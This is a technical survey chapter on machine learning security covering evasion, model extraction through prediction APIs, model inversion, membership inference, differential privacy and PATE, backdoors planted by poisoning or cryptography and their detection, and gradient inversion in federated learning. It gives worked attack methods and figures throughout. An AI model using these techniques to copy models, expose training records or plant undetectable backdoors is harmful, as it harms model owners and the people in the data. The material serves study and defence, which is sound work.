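In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four (17.3%) reported a circumvention of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning, two of them poisoning and three evasion. In one evasion case, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Other answers described data breaches, stolen computing power and similar incidents, or were too vague to classify.

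Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the model's inputs, that their application gave no opportunity for it, or that nobody would gain from it. These are good reasons for a company that analyses its own measurements behind a firewall. Respondents from IT security companies rated evasion as significantly more relevant than others did, which makes sense, since their products check files and messages written by attackers.

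The survey is reasonable evidence that most companies had not noticed sophisticated evasion by 2022, but it can't show how often evasion succeeded. A malicious file that a detector accepts usually raises no alarm, so the company using the detector has nothing to report. Grosse and colleagues also recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities, and fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning.

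Attackers also tend to use the easiest method that works. If defenders stop the crude tricks, optimised attacks become worth the effort. Biggio described an experiment in which his group added pieces of harmless programs to Windows malware, using a search program to choose the additions without access to any detector's weights. The altered files got past several of the commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal. A maker of antivirus software would want to know about this weakness even if real attackers had not used it.

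The objection is more convincing as a criticism of what researchers chose to study. Much of the work concerned invisible changes to photographs, yet somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. Malware writers don't care whether a change is invisible as long as the program still runs. Defences designed around such practical limits have sometimes done much better than those for photographs. Biggio reported that retraining a web firewall against disguised database attacks raised its detection rate for them from 40% to more than 90%. He thought securing the model alone could help where there are few inputs and an attacker has little freedom to change them. A photograph, by contrast, can give an attacker 150,528 values to adjust freely.

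### Robust accuracy and the law

On CIFAR-10, the standard test for adversarial training, robust accuracy under changes of up to 8/255 rose slowly, from 45.8% in 2017 to 74% in 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached the higher figure with much larger networks and many artificially generated training images. Ordinary networks classify nearly all of the unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that more computation alone would raise robust accuracy to a plateau of about 90%, but that the amount needed would be impractical. People also scored only about 90% on the altered images, partly because some of the changes make a tiny picture look like something else. In October 2025 Biggio judged that more than 20 years of work had made only small progress, and blamed the difficulty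 of testing defences reliably.

Lawmakers have nevertheless made protection against these attacks a legal duty. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't specify which changes to an input a system must withstand. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

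## Models rented by the query and what their answers reveal, 2014–2022

By the mid-2010s a company could get a model without employing anyone who knew how to build one. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller firm called BigML offered cloud services that trained a model on a table of data the customer uploaded. The customer's apps sent new records to the service and received predictions. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions. Google's minimum price was $0.50 for 1,000 queries.

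Google's and Amazon's services didn't let customers download a model's weights, even if they had supplied the data to train it. But along with each predicted class, the services returned confidence scores, which Amazon reported to 16 significant digits. An attacker who had once needed thousands of yes-or-no answers to map a spam filter could now buy much more informative answers for a fraction of a cent each.

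### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it took to copy such a model. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a popular method that multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight, adds an intercept $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Anyone who sees the probability can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds:

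$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b.$$

The attacker chose $x$ and knows the left side, so each answer is a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the intercept. With $d+1$ unknowns, $d+1$ suitable queries are enough. For a model with two features, the attacker needs three:

| Input | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | $b=0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1+b=1$ |
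| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | $w_2+b=-1$ |

The intercept is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. The attacker can now calculate, without paying for another query, that the service would return 0.881 for the input (3, 1). The queries have to be independent of one another. A third query at (2, 0), for example, would have revealed nothing about the second weight.

Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class logistic regression models trained on several public datasets. Each copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price, copying such a model would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, so training a model on more records does not make it harder to copy.

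Neural networks also return scores that depend smoothly on their weights, but the equations relating the two are not linear, so the attacker trains a copy to reproduce the scores. For a small network with 2,225 weights, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 98.7% of test inputs, and five times as many queries raised the agreement to 99.96%.

Attacking a decision tree requires a different approach. A tree applies a series of tests to a record, such as whether an applicant's income is above $40,000, and gives the same answer for every record that ends up on the same branch. The attacker can use the exact confidence score to identify the branch. To find the income threshold, the attacker changes the income, keeping everything else fixed, until the score jumps, then does the same for the other features. BigML also answered queries with missing values, which helped the attacker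 further because an empty query stops at the first test in the tree.

Tramèr and colleagues tested these attacks on Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained themselves as the victims. Every copy in this table matched its original on all tested inputs:

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
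| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applicants | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The digit model had ten classes, each with 64 weights and an intercept, for a total of 650 unknowns. The census model took more queries because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into bins before using them, so the attackers first had to find the bins' edges.

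These models were small, and the services' documentation revealed most of what the attackers needed to know about the model type. An attacker who doesn't know the type can try several and check each copy against answers set aside for testing. Large language models have far too many weights to copy this way, although researchers later recovered parts of some.

### Working backwards to a person

Copying a model harms its owner, but a model's answers can also harm the people it describes. The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, depends partly on the patient's genes. A research consortium had built a model that predicts the dose from genetic markers, clinical history and facts such as age. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) ran such models in reverse to predict patients' genetic markers, an attack they called model inversion.

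Suppose the model predicts a dose of 35 mg a week for a man of a certain age and weight if he has one gene variant, and 21 mg if he has another. An acquaintance who knows his age and weight, and that he takes 22 mg, can try both variants in the model and choose the one whose predicted dose is closer to 22 mg.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, questioned in 2016 whether this was a breach of privacy. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) took up his argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The link between genes and dose holds for everybody, so the acquaintance could make the same inference about a man who had never taken part in the study. Dwork's example of Mary makes the same point: she is a smoker whose premiums rise after a study, whether or not she took part in it. The attack on the warfarin model was only about 4% more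 accurate for patients in the training data than for others.

The criticism is right about the training data, but once such a model is public, anyone who learns the patient's dose also learns something about his genes. Keeping his dose confidential can prevent this, but protecting the training records can't.

Fredrikson and colleagues also tried differential privacy on the dosing models, but the noise needed to stop the attack made the risk of harm to patients too high. In *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, an article from WID at the University of Wisconsin, Fredrikson said that ideally the attacker would have been much less successful, with no additional harm to patients. McSherry's argument suggests that they couldn't have both because noise strong enough to hide the link between genes and dose also hides what the doctor needs to know.

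Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's 2015 paper *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* applied the idea to face recognition, often reconstructing a recognisable face from only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. The model could recognise 40 people. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attacker without the model's weights needed about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes, to reconstruct one face. They instead copied the model first, with 41,216 queries and ten hours of computing, and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. This took about a twentieth of the queries needed to attack the 40 faces one at a time, though for a single face the direct attack took fewer queries and less time.

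Shokri and colleagues objected that such a composite looks like somebody only because each class in a face recogniser contains one person. When they inverted a network trained to recognise cats, ships and other objects, they got unrecognisable images. This is a good reason not to expect model inversion to recover training records in general. But the attack still reveals what the 40 people look like, because an average of one person's photographs resembles that person.

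### Finding out who was in the training data

Shokri and colleagues wanted to measure what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. In their attack, membership inference, the attacker already has a person's complete record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it.

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, but a score that is suspiciously high for one class may be normal for another. The attacker can learn which scores are suspicious for each class by training imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. If the target was built with Google's service, the attacker can use the same service to train the shadow models without knowing what kind of model it produces.

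The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on. They query it with those records and an equal number of new ones, and label the answers "in" or "out". They then train another classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Finally, they send the person's record to the target model and use the attack model to classify the answer.

In the main test, each record showed which of 600 products a shopper had bought, and the target model, trained on 10,000 records, sorted shoppers into 100 buying styles. Half of the records tested were members of the training data, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time. When the attack called a record a member, it was right 94% of the time for the median class of the model trained by Google, and 74% of the time for the one trained with Amazon's default settings. It missed very few members of either training set.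 On a Google model trained on hospital stays in Texas, the attack was right more than 70% of the time for half of the 100 medical procedures.

An attacker with no shopping records can generate some by starting with a random record, querying the target model, and keeping changes that raise its confidence. With shadow models trained on these records, the attack still had a precision of 90% but found only 53% of the members. Each generated record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records in the experiment would have cost about $2,300 at Google's minimum price.

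Simpler attacks soon did almost as well. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model instead of many. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) used a threshold instead of an attack model and came close to the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a version in which the attacker assumes a record was in the training data if the model is very confident about it.

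These attacks work best on models that overfit, which means they do much better on their training data than on new data. Shokri and colleagues compared several models trained by Google:

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
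| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Locations visited, 30 classes | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

Where the gap between training and test accuracy was tiny, the attack was no better than guessing. But overfitting doesn't fully explain the leakage. The location model overfitted about as much as the 100-class purchase model but leaked far less, and one of the Amazon models overfitted more than Google's but also leaked less. The number of classes matters too, because scores for 100 classes give the attacker more information than scores for two.

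Testing on records of which half are members also makes the attack look more precise than it would be if members were rare. On the purchase model with 100 classes, it found 99.4% of the members, and 93.5% of the records it flagged were members, which implies that it also flagged about 7% of non-members. If an attacker used it on a million people, of whom 10,000 were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 9,940 people and wrongly flag about 68,000, so about seven out of eight flags would be false.

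Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. In a balanced test, an attack that identifies 10% of the training-set members with certainty and flags nobody else is right 55% of the time. An attack that does slightly better than a coin toss on everyone can score the same, but only the first can expose a particular person. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues urged researchers to report how many members an attack finds when its false-alarm rate is very low. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tested 990,000 non-members would wrongly flag about 990 of them.

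### Rounding or hiding the scores

Since the attacks used confidence scores, the obvious defence was to round them, but rounding does little against extraction. In the example with two features, a score of 0.73 instead of 0.731 gives a weight of 0.995 instead of 1. Rounding to 0.7 gives 0.85, but few customers would want scores that coarse. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect how well logistic regression models with several classes could be copied. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but still much better than copies made without scores. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because more branches then shared the same score.

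When a service returns only the predicted class, an attacker has to search for the boundary between classes, as Lowd and Meek had done with spam filters. Their method needed about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues used 827 queries to make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. They repeatedly trained a copy and queried the original on the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain. Copying small neural networks with about 99% agreement took 108,200 queries, which would cost about $54 at Google's minimum price. That might deter someone who only wants to save on fees, but not someone trying to get past a fraud detector.

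Hiding scores was also a weak defence against membership inference. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a model they had trained on purchase data was 92% accurate. Rounding the model's scores to one decimal place lowered this only to 89%, and returning just the class lowered it to 66%. The class alone still reveals some information about membership because the model makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data. If it classifies every training record and 66% of new ones correctly, an attacker who guesses that only the correctly classified records were in the training data will be right 67% of the time in a test with equal numbers of training and new records.

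Regularisation, the penalty on large weights that the Berkeley group had suggested as a defence against poisoning, worked better because it reduces overfitting. On the purchase model, a moderate penalty lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty made the attack barely better than guessing but lowered the model's accuracy to 63%. But on the hospital data, a penalty strong enough to stop the attack cut the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. Regularisation also does not guarantee protection against a better attack.

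### Adding noise to every training step

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. The simplest way to apply it would be to train a network normally and add noise to the finished weights. But nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, added the noise during training instead. Each step of their method works as follows:

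1. Choose a random group of about $L$ records.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record, showing how the weights should change to lower the loss on it. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the total.
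5. Divide by $L$ and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

With a step size of $\eta$, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\text{noise}\right).$$

Suppose $C=4$ and $\sigma=4$. An unusual patient's record might have a gradient of length 100, which would stand out in the total. After clipping, the record can move the total by at most 4, while the noise in each coordinate of the total has a standard deviation of 16. Patterns shared by many records still add up over the group and over thousands of steps, while the noise tends to cancel out. If $C$ is too small, clipping distorts the direction of the step, and if it is too large, the method must add more noise.

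Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, ε. Abadi and colleagues used a version of differential privacy in which the guarantee may fail with a small probability δ, here one in 100,000. They kept track of the budget with a method called the moments accountant. For a possible result $o$ of a training step, the privacy loss is

$$c(o)=\ln\frac{\Pr[o\text{ with the record}]}{\Pr[o\text{ without it}]}.$$

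Adding up the worst possible loss at every step would greatly overstate the total, because most steps don't use the record at all and the noise is rarely at its most revealing. The accountant instead computes $\alpha(\lambda)=\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda c}]$, which summarises the whole range of possible losses, for several values of $\lambda$. It takes the largest value over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record. These values add up from step to step, and at the end they give

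$$\delta=\min_\lambda \exp\Bigl(\sum_{\text{steps}}\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon\Bigr).$$

After 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data with $\sigma=4$, the moments accountant gives an ε of 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training. After four times as many steps, ε only doubles, to 2.55. *Super-convergence and Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that the most popular software libraries by then combined the moments accountant with a related method called Rényi accounting.

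Abadi and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2016, for handwritten digits and for the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

| ε | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.3% | 80% |
| 8 | 97% | 73% |
| 4 | not reported | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 90% | not reported |

The photograph results understate how much accuracy is lost by adding privacy. The best networks without privacy reached about 96.5% at the time, and the private one used layers already trained on a similar collection, which Abadi and colleagues treated as public.

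The stronger guarantees greatly reduced accuracy, even for recognizing digits. With ε at 0.5, the network made nearly six times as many mistakes as it did without privacy protection. With ε at 8, it made fewer than twice as many, but an attacker who initially saw a 50% chance that a record was in the training data could in theory become more than 99.9% sure. Real attackers may learn much less, because ε sets only an upper limit on what they can learn. The private networks also performed almost equally well on training data and new data, which removes the main clue that membership inference relies on.

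The guarantee holds against an attacker who has the weights, and even against one who controls the rest of the training data, but it doesn't keep the weights secret. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a useless program that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero. The program is perfectly private, but anyone can still extract the weights by solving equations.

### Learning from a vote

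*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) proposed Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method that leaves the training of each model unchanged. The data holder splits the private records into separate parts, say 250, and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. For a new input, every teacher votes for a class. PATE then adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the class with the highest noisy count.

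A person whose record is in one part can affect only one teacher's vote. If 210 of the 250 teachers label an image as a 3, neither that vote nor the noise is likely to change the result. If the vote is 126 to 124, one person's record could affect the result, but the noise makes either outcome about equally likely.

The data holder can't let customers query the teachers indefinitely, because each announced result uses some of the privacy budget. The teachers' weights may also contain details of their training records. The data holder therefore uses the vote to label a limited number of public images, then trains another model, the student, on these and on other, unlabeled images. Customers get only the student, and they can query it as often as they like, or even inspect its weights, without using more of the budget.

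For handwritten digits, a student with only 100 labels from the vote reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for a model trained directly on all the data. A simple calculation gave an ε of 5.8 for those 100 labels. A more detailed one gave 2.04, because it accounted for how little near-unanimous votes reveal. On photographs of house numbers, the student reached 90.7%, compared with 92.8% for a model trained without privacy, but ε was 8.19. With half as many labels, ε fell to 5.04 and accuracy to 82.7%. Because the detailed calculation uses the private votes, ε itself can reveal a little about the data, and Papernot and colleagues reported it without the noise needed to prevent this.

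PATE lost less accuracy on digits than Abadi and colleagues' method at a similar ε, but it needs public data of the same kind, which their method doesn't strictly require. It also needs a lot of private data to divide among its teachers. Each digit teacher had 240 training images and was right only about 84% of the time on average, so the method depended on the teachers making different mistakes. A hospital with records from 500 patients with a rare disease could give each of 250 teachers only two.

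## Backdoors, federated learning and shared model files, 2016–2026

By 2017, training a large image-recognition network could take weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs). *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) noted that two days before a major conference deadline that year, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs hit its maximum of $144 an hour. Few companies owned that much computing power, so many paid a cloud provider to train their network, or downloaded a finished one and adapted it. Hospitals and phone makers also shared the work of training, because they wanted to train one model on sensitive records held in many places without collecting the records. In each case, the model's user has to trust people whose work they can't fully check.

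Gu and colleagues studied a case in which a customer sends training images and a network design to an outside trainer and gets back the weights. The customer tests the network on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer can't add a separate part to detect a trigger, because the customer would notice the changed design. The trainer therefore has to find weights that make the original network both classify ordinary images accurately and respond to the trigger.

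The researchers did this by poisoning the training data with copies of some images, adding a trigger to each copy and giving it a wrong label. For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in a corner was enough. Across all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another, the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9% of triggered digits got the attacker's label.

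They then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a picture the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and it was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit.

| Trigger | Average accuracy, no trigger present | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no trigger present | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
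|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at average accuracy would probably accept all three backdoored networks. Their accuracy on speed-limit signs was 4 to 12 points lower than a clean network's, but the customer would have no clean network for comparison. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

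To make an adversarial example, an attacker has to compute an input that exploits errors the model already makes. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance, and it can be something as simple as a yellow sticky note, which anyone can use.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when an innocent user adapts the network to another task. The user kept the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and trained the last three from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs.

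| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived because some neurons in the early layers responded only to the trigger, and the user had not retrained those layers. To strengthen the backdoor, the attacker multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20 before releasing the network. Retraining still removed much of the effect. Before retraining, a backdoor designed to cause random errors had reduced the US network's accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%.

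### Looking for a backdoor

The customer can also defend a model by removing neurons that respond only to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) proposed deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then training the rest a little further on clean data. This completely disabled most backdoors designed to produce a particular wrong answer. On traffic signs, where the backdoor only had to cause any error, the attacker's success rate fell from 99% to 29%.

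An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task. Against such a backdoor, fine-pruning, which combines pruning with further training, cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 37%. Further training alone worked equally well. Both defenses require clean data and some of the training the customer had hoped to avoid.

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains. For each class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, that minimise

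$$\sum_i \ell\big(f_w((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\;t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The first term is small if the patch makes the network classify every image as $t$, and the second penalizes large patches. Getting the network to classify any sign as a "warning" normally takes a patch that covers much of the picture. If the network has a backdoor leading to "speed limit", a patch the size of a note is enough to get any sign classified as "speed limit". The program therefore compares the patches for all the classes and flags a class if its patch is unusually small, defined as an anomaly index above 2.

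This search takes longer the more classes there are, and it can both raise false alarms and miss real backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a patch that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. On small photographs, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck before it finds a real trigger. In tests reported in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), Neural Cleanse gave correct results for only one combination of network and dataset, even though the trigger was small and simple. For two combinations it always reported a backdoor, and for the others it never did. The deepest networks were the hardest to judge.

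Attackers can also avoid the kind of backdoor that Neural Cleanse looks for by using a large trigger or several triggers, or by making the wrong answer depend on the input, as *SoK* (2023) notes. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse also missed backdoors built into a network's design instead of its weights.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

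Researchers kept inventing better detectors and better-hidden backdoors, and it was unclear whether either side could win. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that cannot be detected. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications, and the firm secretly sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last ones in the requested amount.

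Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one with a public key. The dishonest firm adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants.

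Without the secret key, no efficient program can find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. But somebody who examines the model's weights might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks, such as

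$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

in which the trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the final weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, which has a hidden relation to a secret vector $s$. Adding $s$ to the input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. For example, $\cos(2\pi\times0.1)\approx0.81$ becomes $\cos(2\pi\times0.6)\approx-0.81$. Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

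To distinguish these vectors from honestly generated ones, a detector would have to solve lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and use as a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction, for a network with a different kind of unit, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern affecting only a few of many noisy measurements. This type of backdoor has a disadvantage for the attacker, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $s$ and use it on any application.

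Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. But they called the second construction a proof of concept, because in practice all of a network's layers are usually trained, and they left open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. They also expected backdoors planted by data poisoning, such as those in *BadNets*, to leave statistical traces. The proofs therefore have little bearing on attacks by an outsider who can only add training examples.

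They also examined defences that don't require finding the backdoor:

- The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training program. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the bank also has to make sure that the random numbers are honest. The method doesn't help a bank that hired the firm for its expertise and has no program of its own to specify.
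- The bank could train the network further. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that its gradient is always zero, in which case further gradient training changes nothing.
- The bank could add noise to each application and average the answers, as in the randomised smoothing used against adversarial examples. This neutralises a backdoor if the change that activates it is much smaller than the noise. A firm that knows the noise level can plan for a larger change.

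Goldwasser and three co-authors published a paper in 2025 on removing backdoors without detecting them, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites.

### Training without collecting the data

Google wanted its phone keyboards to predict the next word, and the best training data for this were the messages people typed, which also contained passwords and private conversations. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving the messages on the phones and named the approach federated learning. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the new weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to phones with more data:

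$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples on phone $k$ and $n$ is the total. If a phone with 300 examples returns 0.8 for some weight and a phone with 100 returns 0.4, the new value is 0.7.

A phone could instead send a single gradient in each round, but training would then need far more rounds, and phones often have slow or expensive connections. Letting each phone take many training steps in each round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging worked because all the phones started each round from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result was much worse than either model.

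An update can't contain more information than the data that produced it, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that some updates reveal exactly which words a person has typed. If a model has a separate weight for each word, training changes only the weights for words that appear in the person's messages.

### What an update reveals

Many networks contain layers that multiply their inputs by weights and add a number called a bias. With two inputs, one unit of such a layer computes $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $z$, the gradient for the bias is $g$, and the gradients for the two weights are $gx_1$ and $gx_2$. Anyone who receives these gradients can recover the inputs by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. If the bias gradient is 0.3 and the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.5), the input was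 (2, 5).

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the input to any fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input, can be recovered from the layer's gradients unless they are all zero. This holds regardless of how the rest of the network is designed.

Clients usually combine the gradients of several records, which makes the records harder to recover. If a second record, (4, 1), adds 0.1 to the bias gradient and (0.4, 0.1) to the weight gradients, the totals become 0.4 and (1.0, 1.6). Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (2.5, 4), a mixture of the two records that matches neither. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) uses the way records mix in the gradients to narrow the search for the original inputs. Without noise, the server can typically work out how many records the client combined.

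Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, to which this division doesn't apply. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for the data instead. Their attacker starts with random noise $x'$ and a random label $y'$, computes the gradient these would produce, and adjusts both to minimise

$$\bigl\|\nabla_w \ell(f_w(x'),y')-\nabla_w \ell(f_w(x),y)\bigr\|^2,$$

where the second gradient is the one the victim sent. The recovered photographs were almost identical to the originals. The attack also recovered most of the text of three sentences from a conference website, using gradients from the language model BERT.

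Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on untrained networks, which they had modified to make the search easier. The attack worked only for groups of up to eight images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Adding enough noise to the gradients to stop it reduced the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. Setting the smallest gradients to zero was more practical. The images became unrecognisable when more than about 20% of the gradients were zeroed, and earlier work had compressed gradients far more than this without losing accuracy. But Zhu and colleagues tested this defence only against their original attack, not against one designed to cope with missing gradients.

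Geiping and colleagues found that the earlier method failed completely on a trained network of a more realistic design. By matching only the gradient's direction and ignoring its length, they recovered recognisable photographs from a trained network with 152 layers. The amount of leakage varied a lot between photographs, from a clear image of two fish to almost nothing of a black swan. They could still recover several images when a client averaged the gradients of 100.

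Valadi, Beerens and colleagues' *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) was more reassuring: recovering images from modern networks configured for good performance appeared "improbable", even when an update came from a single image. Three object detectors also resisted the attack under normal training. The study assumed a server that follows the rules but studies every update it receives. It excluded attackers who already have a model of what the client's images look like, and such attackers can do considerably better.

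Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct sensitive information from the weights they exchanged, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues cite this as a case of uncertainty stopping useful work, and say that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning. However, Valadi and colleagues tested only images, while the healthcare providers used tables of patient data.

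Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, recovered exact records of tabular data, even from updates that combined many records. In their attack, a malicious server changes the weights it sends out. A common type of unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, so a record that doesn't activate the unit contributes nothing to its gradient. The server gives several units the same weights but different biases, so that each responds to a slightly different set of records.

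In the example with two records, suppose one unit responds to both and another responds only to (4, 1). Their bias gradients are 0.4 and 0.1, and their weight gradients are (1.0, 1.6) and (0.4, 0.1). Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves 0.3 and (0.6, 1.5), and dividing the weight difference by the bias difference again gives (2, 5). This assumes that a record contributes equally to every unit it activates. Diana and colleagues also found a test for whether exactly one record lies between two units. Without it, an attacker looking at a table of numbers could hardly tell a real patient's record from a mixture of several.

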